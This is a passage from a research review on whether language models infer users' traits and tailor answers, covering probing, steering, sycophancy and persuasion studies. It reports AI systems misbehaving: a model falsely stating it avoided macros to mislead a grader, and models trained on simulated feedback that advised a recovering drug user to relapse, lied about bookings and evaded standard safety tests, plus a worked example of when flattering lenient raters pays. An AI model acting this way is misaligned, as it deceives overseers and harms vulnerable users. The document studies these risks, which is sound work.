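where α sets the strength. If the prompt is unchanged but the answer now suits the other group, that direction can influence the model's behaviour. Any large push disturbs a model, so a fair test also tries a random direction of the same size.

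Steering can also change more than researchers intend. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a different value of one user trait. The model's multiple-choice answers about that trait changed 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random direction, but its answers about twelve other traits also changed, 37% of the time on average. Even if steering changed only the answers about the intended trait, this would show only that steering of that strength can change answers, and an ordinary conversation may not involve any influence that strong.

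### The dashboard study

In the best-known work of this kind, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to build a dashboard that would show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They probed the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot for four user traits. Because they could find no suitable chats by users with known traits, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations with invented users.

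They trained two sets of probes. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation and recorded the activations there. For the control probes, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's last message. They then steered the model with each set while it answered 30 questions per trait. Steering counted as successful if GPT-4 could tell which of two answers was meant for which group.

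| Trait | Reading probe accuracy | Control probe accuracy | Steering success, reading probe | Steering success, control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Sex | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The researchers chose questions whose answers might well depend on the trait, such as what to wear on a first date, so these success rates don't apply to ordinary requests. But some of the effects were unexpected. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot initially mentioned both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers steered it towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

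The control probes are better evidence of unasked inference, because the reading probes' extra sentence raises the subject. Adding the sentence made little difference with invented users, but more with real text. On five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users, the reading probe for sex scored 85% and the control probe 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes had learned from requests to a chatbot and did not transfer well to other writing. Another possible explanation is that the model makes part of the inference only when the sentence prompts it to.

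The researchers also had 19 people use the dashboard. Its accuracy on age, sex and education rose during the conversations, to an average of 78% after six turns. Always guessing "adult woman with a degree" would have been more accurate, at about 86%, because all 19 had university degrees, almost certainly all were between 18 and 64, and 11 were women. The dashboard also started each conversation at "unknown", so some of the rise probably came from it simply beginning to show guesses.

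Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which the dashboard was wrong about the user but still matched how the chatbot was treating them. One man, for example, kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female.

### A picture of the person or a trace of the words?

A high probe accuracy means little if the wording alone gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging a probe's score R against two reference points. The floor F is the score that simple features of the input can reach, and the ceiling C is the best score that anything could reach from the full input. The probe's real achievement is then

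U = (R − F) / (C − F),

the share of the available room that it covers. When Garg applied this to the dashboard study, a classifier that used only the wording did about as well as the probes. For age, both scored 98%. Since no ceiling can exceed 100%, the room was at most two points, too little to show whether the model had inferred anything beyond the obvious. The reason is probably how the conversations were made. GPT-3.5 had instructions to make each one reflect the user's trait, and it is likely to have filled them with words that give the trait away.

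Garg's result doesn't settle whether Llama 2 had a picture of its user. The steering results suggest that it had something like one, and so does a comparison by two of the dashboard's creators. In *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) gave the chatbot sentences such as "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", with brands that ranged from cheap to expensive. A probe that detected only the brand name would classify both users as rich. Viégas and Wattenberg concluded that their probe responded to the user's own circumstances.

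Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained their probes to distinguish a user's traits from those of other people the user mentions. Their 2,500 invented users stated their own sex, race and class and mentioned people who differed from them, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". The probes separated the users by these traits almost perfectly in Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, and slightly less well in the much smaller OLMo 2 1B.

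The researchers then tried the same probes on users who had mentioned only a name, a job or a taste. In the three larger models, the probe's reading of the user's sex tracked the real share of women in the user's occupation, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87. Its reading of class tracked the occupation's wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70. OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could also check where its associations might come from. Its readings of sex correlated at about 0.8 with the share of women among people described in that text as doing each job. This fits the idea that models learn to profile authors from ordinary pretraining, although a correlation doesn't prove it.

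A job title still has its own associations, so "nurse" might push the activations in the female direction whoever the nurse is. Training the probes to ignore other people's stated traits makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Which edits move the estimate

*What gives you away*, a forum post, tests which cues matter. Its author took 48 neutral messages to a chatbot, changed one feature at a time to make 520 pairs, and measured how much each edit changed the readings of probes on Llama 3.2 3B.

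| Edit | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|
| Add one emoji | Sex changes from male to female in 15% of the relevant messages |
| Add a luxury phrase such as "five-star" | Socioeconomic status changes in 6 of 10 messages |
| Add a budget word such as "cheapest" | Socioeconomic status changes in 1 of 16 messages |
| Add typos | Education changes in 8% of messages, nearly always downwards |
| Use only lower case, or drop punctuation | Education falls in 7% of messages |
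| Expand contractions, or swap American and British spelling | Almost no effect on any trait |

Of the edits tested, emojis changed the estimate of sex the most, followed by explicit statements about oneself. More complex grammar raised the estimate of education. When the author repeated the test on three larger models from the Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, largely the same edits mattered for each trait, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, though the sizes of the effects varied. Someone who wanted to avoid being profiled by these probes would therefore gain much more by leaving out emojis than by changing "colour" to "color".

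However, these readings describe a person poorly. The probe gave a neutral message a 94% chance of coming from a man, and adding "as a mum of three" lowered this only to about 50%. Mentioning that one is a mother should nearly settle the question, but the phrase changed the odds by a factor of only about 16, and "as a dad of three" changed them by about as much in the other direction. The male default may come partly from the probe, since the model answered "male" only 78% of the time when asked directly about the writer of a neutral message.

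Some of the readings also seem to reflect gendered words in the text rather than the writer's sex. Mentioning a brother or a sister shifted the estimate of the writer's sex towards that of the relative, and "My husband and I" was rated as more male than "My wife and I". A larger model might distinguish the writer from the husband more reliably.

The estimates can change quickly. In another informal experiment with the same Llama model, a new user took over partway through each of 48 invented conversations, for instance a mother taking over from her child. A probe for age detected the change almost immediately if the new user announced it, and within about two turns otherwise. But when asked to name the user's age group, the model mostly answered "child", regardless of who was typing.

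Such quick updating can override what users have said about themselves. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights. In some of them, the user first stated an age, sex, race or social class, then spent six rounds asking about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a different group. For several groups, the models' internal estimate moved to the stereotype despite what the user had said. This happened with sex in all three models, so a model might classify a man who asked about clothing design as a woman.

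Forgetting could explain part of this. One measure was which group the model considered most likely to complete the sentence "I think the gender of this user is". By the end of conversations about neutral topics, Gemma's top answer matched the user's stated gender only 69% of the time. But stereotyped topics also shifted the estimate when users had stated nothing about themselves, most clearly for sex and race, and forgetting can't explain that. Steering moved the estimates back towards what users had said, so it could be a safeguard.

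### Real conversations

Most of these probes were trained on invented users or explicit statements, so they may miss what a model infers from ordinary chat. Holmov and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations and adversarial prompts, using probes that predicted the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user. On Llama 3.1, probes trained on explicit statements had an F1 score, averaged over the possible answers, of 0.99 on similar statements but only 0.43 on the natural text. Probes trained on the natural text scored 0.70.

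The researchers read the activations before they asked the model anything, so the activations already contained some of what determined its later answers. One of the thirteen traits was how far the user trusts AI, which would be more useful than age to a model trying to get a bad answer approved. But the researchers didn't check whether the model's guesses were true, and they compared their probes with random numbers rather than with a classifier that used only the wording. Garg's objection therefore applies here too.

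Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on Gemma and Llama to predict the actual traits of real users, using the PRISM conversations and a second dataset. In some of the later layers, the probes did better than always guessing the same answer. This is a modest result, since each model has many layers to choose from.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, starts from a model's "revealed belief", the user trait that its answers imply. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated that person as living in Japan, whether or not they do. The researchers trained a decoder, a copy of Llama that receives the original model's activations and answers questions in plain English about what the original has inferred.

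On PRISM conversations, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B identified the user's real gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief about the user's gender more often, 73% of the time. The researchers found that belief by having Llama write a Wikipedia-style profile or an obituary of the user. These tasks require the model to choose a gender, so it may not have settled on one before.

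With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the decoder was right 47% of the time, about the score that always guessing the same answer would get on PRISM. When asked directly, the model was right 26% of the time on an open question and 6% on multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable.

A decoder is also a language model, so it could be inferring the trait itself from traces of the text. To test this, the researchers changed the activations until the decoder named a different trait, then checked whether Llama's answers changed too. Llama's answers usually changed when the decoder read every layer. When it read a single middle layer, Llama's behaviour changed much less, so a decoder can read information without finding what the model uses. The researchers also strengthened 14 units linked to France. Llama's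 answers shifted towards France and the decoder's readings did too, although its training had included nothing like this.

### Would the model's visible reasoning show it?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but evidence from 2026 suggests that they often leave out their guesses about the user. An overseer who reads the reasoning may therefore miss those guesses.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for details of loan applications that changed a model's decision without appearing in its reasoning. It found three such biases in an ordinary Qwen model and three in QwQ-32B, a related model trained to reason at length. Results were more encouraging in an earlier study where researchers planted a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Reasoning models acknowledged the hint's influence 59% of the time, and other models 7%. The loan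 study suggests that models can put a planted hint into words more easily than associations they absorbed in training. Inferences about a rater's age or temper would be more like those associations.

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) classified 27,308 pieces of written reasoning from five models and found that gender-biased answers often came without any openly biased statement. Both studies concern people described in a task, not the user. According to Holmov and colleagues' summary, a study by Zhong and colleagues found that frontier models changed their behaviour according to who the user seemed to be, but their output rarely mentioned the user's apparent identity.

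Asking a model is also an unreliable way to find out whether it has formed a picture of the user. In the dashboard study, Llama 2 declined to guess the user's sex in 88% of conversations, although the probe could read it from the activations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when GPT-5 chose between two jobs for a user, it recommended the stereotypically male one 83% of the time if its notes about the user listed a sport associated with men, and 63% of the time if they listed a sport associated with women.

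Nearly all the evidence from activations comes from open models with at most 70 billion weights, most of them much smaller. An exception is Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description, so a description scores well only if it preserves the information in the activation. The descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers trust broad themes that recur over many tokens and look for independent confirmation.

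They used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly described the user as a non-native English speaker and named the language of the reply well before the reply began. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The only way to predict the answer's language in these examples was to guess the writer's native language. The model seems to have learned to make that guess unasked, and then made it about people whose prompts gave no evidence for it.

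A case from the training of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, is closer to a rater's situation. The model was told to write a program without macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. According to descriptions of its activations, the line was a way to mislead whoever would grade the work, though the model's written output never mentioned a grader. This is a single transcript, and the model inferred only that a grader existed, not what the grader was like.

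## Do models change their answers to fit the reader they infer?

A model can infer things about its user without changing its answers to fit. To test whether it does change them, researchers keep the request fixed, vary the stated or implied information about the user, and compare the answers.

Models should sometimes answer different readers differently. A child and a physics student who both ask why things fall should get different explanations, and both can be correct. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) also accepts that fitting the depth of an answer to a user's stated expertise can be appropriate. Sometimes a fact about the reader changes the right answer. For example, the right dose of a medicine can depend on the reader's age.

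Tailoring becomes a problem when it changes a judgement and nothing about the reader justifies the change. If two people ask whether the same proof is valid, the verdict shouldn't depend on how educated they sound. A rough test is to let each reader see the other's answer. A child might not follow the explanation of gravity given to a student, but it wouldn't contradict the one given to the child. Two people who got opposite verdicts on the same proof would know the model had misled one of them.

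### Users who say who they are

The simplest experiments state the reader's traits outright. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) put short invented biographies before questions, and models tended to give the answer the person in the biography would favour. On questions about philosophy and language research, the largest model did so more than 90% of the time. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was also lower when the biography described a "very uneducated" user than when it described a "very educated" one.

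Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) point out in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that the education test used a single dataset and models that the public could not access, and reported no accuracy without a biography. They ran a fuller version on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. On TruthfulQA, all three were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English than with no biography. On 1,000 science exam questions, the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users could have been due to chance.

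Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking. In one, Claude told the user that the terminology seemed to lie outside "life experiences in your small village". These refusals are hard to defend as useful adaptation, because Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users. The biographies were crude, though, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the effect.

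In a replication the same year, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) gave six models 750 reasoning questions that they had checked by hand. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point with either kind of biography, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Their test statistic implies that the true average drop for uneducated users is unlikely to be more than about three points.

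Both studies included Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, so differences between models cannot fully explain why the results disagree. Differences between the questions may explain more. Unlike most reasoning puzzles, TruthfulQA questions have a tempting false answer that a model might expect a less educated person to believe. But this doesn't explain why Claude also did worse on the science questions for less educated users.

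The evidence on political identity is stronger and more recent. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news events. Each prompt described the user as one of nine American political types, included an opinion from the user, did both, or did neither. A panel of three models, including two of the 13, scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

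All 13 models shifted towards the politics of the label, even when the user expressed no opinion. The distance between a model's furthest shifts right and left ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. Models that shifted more with the label tended to shift less with a stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi even moved away from stated opinions, shifting 6.9 points to the right when the label said "Committed Conservatives" but the user argued a left-wing case. A sycophancy test that used only stated opinions would therefore have made Kimi look fairly robust.

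A shift in response to a label may also be harder to notice. The judges found that 18% of replies treated one position as the only defensible one when the model had no information about the user, compared with 30% when it had a label and 38% when it had an opinion.

However, the instructions told the models that they were writing an analysis for a user with the given background and must not mention that background. A model could reasonably take that as a request to write for a conservative or progressive audience. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how far a model would shift if nobody had drawn its attention to the user's politics.

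None of these studies required the model to infer the trait being tested. Neither did *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time. Its instructions told the models to use the information participants had given and not to speculate further, and the paper calls the effects of inferred traits "an important gap". Models may also process stated and inferred traits differently. The probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on stated traits did much worse on natural text, in Qwen3 and OLMo 3 as well as in Llama.

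### Users who only write

Studies in which the model can only infer a trait from a person's writing are more directly relevant to raters, who seldom describe themselves. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used conversations from PRISM, whose participants were rating models. They placed each conversation before a set of new questions on medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries, then compared the answers across groups of participants. The new questions were worded the same for everyone, and the correct answers did not depend on who was asking.

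In some subjects, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered more than half of the questions differently for women and men, or for Black and White users. Older users were less likely to be advised to see a doctor for the same symptoms. Both models suggested lower starting salaries for non-White users, but the largest average gap between any groups was just over $400.

The differences were common, but at least on salaries they were small. With about 8,000 conversations, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where answers are easiest to sway.

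It is also unclear whether the models were responding to an inferred identity. Some participants may have stated their identity outright. Different groups also tend to talk about different subjects, and a conversation about religion or climate could affect the next answer even if the model had inferred nothing about the person. The study adjusted for whether a conversation was about values, controversy or neither, but not for its exact subject.

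Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, controlled for topic more tightly by having GPT-4o write pairs of five-turn conversations on the same topics. In one conversation of each pair, every user message contained a cue to race, sex or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games, but never named the group. Each conversation ended with a request for five films.

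The cues significantly changed the recommendations in 31 of 45 combinations of model and group. Cues that the user was Black or a child did so in all five models, and cues that the user was White did so in none. Combining cues to two traits produced a shift 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate shifts, so a user who reveals several traits may not get a proportionately more tailored answer.

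Larger changes in a model's activations also accompanied larger changes in its recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the relevant direction from the activations could suppress the effect, often more successfully than telling the model to ignore demographics. That instruction sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped.

This is good evidence that implied identity can change an answer. But film recommendations have no correct answer, and someone who asks about playground games may want children's films, though that person could also be a teacher. The experiment does not show that the same cues would change a model's judgment of a proof or an essay.

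The quality of a person's writing can also affect the quality of the answer. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models. The replies mostly did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but prompts with weak organisation, vocabulary or content got replies with the same weaknesses.

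Raising one aspect of a prompt's fluency by a point on a four-point scale improved the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Going from the worst to the best on one aspect would therefore improve it by 0.12 to 0.42 points. A badly organised request is harder to answer, which could explain the difference without the models writing down to a reader they thought less able. Human checkers gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so they had probably lost some detail too.

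Models also pick up a person's style. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 take over one side of conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection written by English learners. They compared each machine-written line with the other speaker's previous line. For length, the measure of similarity was

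1 − |a − b| / (a + b),

where a and b are the lengths of the two lines. Equal lengths score 1, and a ten-word reply to a thirty-word line scores 0.5.

In 39 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, the model matched the other speaker's length significantly better than a random line did, and in 30 it matched it better than the original human reply did. In all 48, the model repeated the other speaker's proper nouns more than a random line did. Larger models and those with post-training generally matched style less, so the effect is probably weaker in commercial assistants than these counts suggest. A model can also copy someone's sentence length without inferring who they are. Style matching could make a rater more comfortable with an answer, but it doesn't change the judgement the answer gives.

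### What the model assumes a user wants

A model's guess about what the user hopes to hear may affect its answer more than a guess about the user's age or sex. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) ask models for such guesses, a method they call Verbalized Assumptions. In the open version, the model gives its three most likely descriptions of the user, with a probability for each. In the structured version, it scores nine assumptions from 0 to 1, including that the user wants validation, that the user wants information, and that the user is right.

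For messages about personal dilemmas and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions, appearing in 12% to 16% of them. For posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For ordinary chatbot conversations, the descriptions were mostly about creative writing. The finding therefore applies to people who ask a model to judge their own conduct, not to users in general.

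The assumption that people want comfort or reassurance fits questions put to a person better than questions put to an AI. Cheng and colleagues asked one group what support the people who wrote 50 forum posts were seeking. Another group imagined putting the same questions to an AI and said what support they would expect. The first group answered comfort or reassurance 68% of the time, and the second 54%. For questions written to ask for reassurance indirectly, the figures were 94% and 58%. The researchers suggest that models learned their assumptions from conversations between people and have not adjusted for what users want from an AI.

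To test whether the assumptions affect answers, the team trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to predict the scores, then steered the models along the probes' directions. Strengthening assumptions such as a wish for emotional support made the replies more validating, and weakening them made the replies less so. Steering had only a small effect on whether the models challenged a user's flawed premise, and weak and inconsistent effects on answers to factual questions, including those containing false beliefs about cancer.

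The results are much stronger evidence for a link between the assumptions and emotional flattery than for a link with factual errors. Even the link with flattery could have another explanation. A direction that detects emotional need in a prompt might also encode a warm tone, so adding it would make the reply warmer without changing what the model had inferred about the user. The researchers partly addressed this by adding sentences such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support", or the opposite, to 300 prompts. Nearly all the probes responded as expected. But when the team used steering to strengthen the assumption that the user wanted objectivity, the replies unexpectedly became more evasive.

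A model may also flatter anyone it talks to, whoever they are. In *No Matter Who You Are*, Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) post-trained a model on conversations that labelled the human speaker "John" instead of the usual "user". The model was then about as sycophantic towards people with names it had never seen in that training as it was towards John. They also found directions in the activations associated with addressing someone. Steering the assistant version of Gemma 2 9B along one of these directions raised the share of correct answers it abandoned when challenged from 75% to 85%. The equivalent direction in the pretrained version had no such effect.

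Changing a name is a weak test of tailoring because it gives the model no new information about anyone's opinions or habits. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat every flattering answer as evidence that a model has inferred what its user is like. If most raters like agreement, a model can please them by agreeing with everyone, without inferring how they differ.

### Memory and user profiles

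Many chatbots now store details about their users, which gives them much more information than a single prompt does. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from forum posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

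The models answered with no history, with a student's full chat history, or with a short profile that a model had written from that history. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with chat history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
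| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Much of the increase in sycophancy with profiles may come from the instruction to personalise the answer, which accompanied each profile. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than what the profile contained. Conversations unrelated to the student also raised sycophancy, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The student's sex, their politics and how well the model understood their personality made no significant difference.

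Political explanations gave a different result. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's chat history. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views, and separately how accurately the model had described their politics. Adding the history did not by itself significantly change how closely the explanations reflected students' views. But explanations scored higher when the model had described a student's politics "very accurately" than when it had declined to guess, by about 0.4 points on a four-point scale for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

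Of the studies here, this one comes closest to following the whole path from a person's ordinary writing to an inference about them to a changed answer. Generous raters could account for part of the result, because they would rate both the model's description of them and its explanations highly. The regression did not control for whether the same students rated the explanations without history more highly. Some students may also have stated their politics during the two weeks. The histories averaged about 34,000 tokens, including the chatbot's replies, far more than a model normally sees from one rater.

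### Does tailoring win people over?

Tailoring would be of little use to a model in training if people didn't respond to it. Most of the direct evidence on whether they do comes from experiments on political persuasion. The best-known positive result is in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online. Some opponents received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

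When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant moved closer to their opponent's side were 81% higher than when two people debated without it. This means that when GPT-4 and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than human opponents.

The 81% reflects both any effect of personal data and the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. GPT-4 significantly outperformed people only when it had the data, but that doesn't by itself show that the data made the difference. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 26% to 161%.

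Larger studies that directly compared tailored and untailored AI found a much smaller effect from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4 in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Messages tailored to the reader's demographics and politics moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

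Those were single messages, but personalisation added little in conversations either. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people, and personalisation added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to use more facts and evidence, made considerably more difference.

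In all three studies, the AI used personal information that participants had reported about themselves. A model that had to guess the same facts from a prompt would sometimes guess wrong, so it would presumably gain even less. However, these experiments measured how much an AI could change people's opinions. To get a good rating, a model can simply agree with the rater, which may be much easier than changing the rater's mind.

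## Can training on ratings teach a model to treat particular raters differently?

If raters differ in what they approve, the best-scoring answer depends on who is rating. Training could then reward a model for working out which kind of rater it has, provided it gains more from correct guesses than it loses from wrong ones.

### When flattering some raters pays

Suppose a model can give an honest answer or a flattering one, and the person who asked then approves or rejects it. Careful raters make up 90% of the pool, and they approve honest answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 30% of the time. Lenient raters make up the other 10%, and they approve honest answers 40% of the time and flattering ones 90% of the time.

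A model that is always honest earns an average reward of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. One that flatters everybody earns 0.36, and one that always knows which kind of rater it has earns 0.81. A model that sorts both kinds of rater with 90% accuracy, and flatters those who look lenient, earns

0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.76,

which is exactly what it would earn by being honest with everyone. Careful raters outnumber lenient ones nine to one, so a 10% error rate means that the model flatters as many careful raters as lenient ones. At 99% accuracy the reward rises to about 0.805.

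Comparing the two answers for a single rater gives the general rule. If q is the probability that the rater is lenient, flattery earns 0.3 + 0.6q and honesty earns 0.8 − 0.4q, so flattery earns more only when q is above one half. With other numbers the threshold moves. If flattering a careful rater loses L in expected approval, and flattering a lenient one gains G, flattery pays when

q > L / (L + G).

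Before the model reads anything, the odds that a rater is lenient are 1 to 9, so the text must be more than nine times as likely to come from a lenient rater for flattery to earn a higher rating on average. Ten of the weak cues from the earlier example, each 1.3 times as likely in one group, would be enough. If only 2% of raters were lenient, the text would have to be more than 49 times as likely, which takes 15 such cues.

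A model can also be honest by default and flatter only the raters it is most confident are lenient. Suppose its evidence is a score that follows a bell curve among lenient raters and another among careful ones, and that splitting the raters at the midpoint classifies them with 90% accuracy. If the model flatters only raters whose score makes them more likely than not to be lenient, it flatters 66% of the lenient raters and under 2% of the careful ones. It then earns 0.786, whereas it gained nothing when the same evidence was reduced to a yes or no at the midpoint.

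Weak evidence still adds almost nothing to the reward. If a cutoff at the midpoint gave 65% accuracy, about the same as GPT-4's when it covertly assessed people's personalities in conversation, the best cutoff would add less than 0.0001.

The model needn't calculate any of this, because training simply strengthens whichever answers scored better on similar prompts.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

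Williams and colleagues tested this incentive directly. They took Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training, and trained it on the reactions of simulated users. Usually another copy of Llama played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The team counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the model towards the first group and away from the second. They repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

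In the first experiments, every simulated user was gameable. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use and theft, agree with extreme political opinions, and tell users that a failed booking had gone through. Similar problems appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The team then mixed the two kinds of user in a setting where the model acted as a therapist. Gameable users approved when the model validated their plans, even harmful ones, while the others preferred advice that set boundaries. The model received a short background on each user before answering. These backgrounds implied that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest appropriately.

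The researchers tested a model trained with 10% gameable users on two versions of a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and feared falling asleep at work. Both versions sent the same message, and only the background differed. The model told the user to take a small hit when the background described the user as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but encouraged the user to stay clean when it described them as willing to explore other ways of managing stress.

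Standard tests did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, presumably because nothing in the test prompts resembled a gameable user's background. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the scores, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated the problem.

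Filtering the training data worked somewhat better. The team used GPT-4o-mini to discard conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. This often reduced bad behaviour, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the remaining borderline ones still taught the model to give harmful answers. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll gives the example of the model telling a user who wanted film festival tickets that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring.

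When Williams and colleagues told the model to explain its motives before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes said openly that manipulating the user would help them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, but caution that the written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### How far the simulation carries over

The study's biggest limit is that no real person rated anything. The researchers wrote the instructions that made gameable users reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority do, and there is some evidence that such a minority exists. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from people using Claude and found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had higher thumbs-up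 rates than the baseline. But these conversations were a small share of the total, and a user who likes to defer to a chatbot may still be right to approve its answer.

The other main limit is that the planted backgrounds made gameable users unusually easy to spot. Follow-up experiments varied this cue, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. When the researchers removed the background and left only the user's message, the model learned even faster if the message made the user's attitude fairly clear. If the attitude was hard to detect, the model did poorly with a single message but well after a second exchange.

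The model could also learn from an arbitrary cue. In another version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this cue faster than it had learned to use descriptions of users as gullible. The researchers suspect that calling a user gullible makes a model more careful at first, so it takes longer to discover the bad answers that get rewarded.

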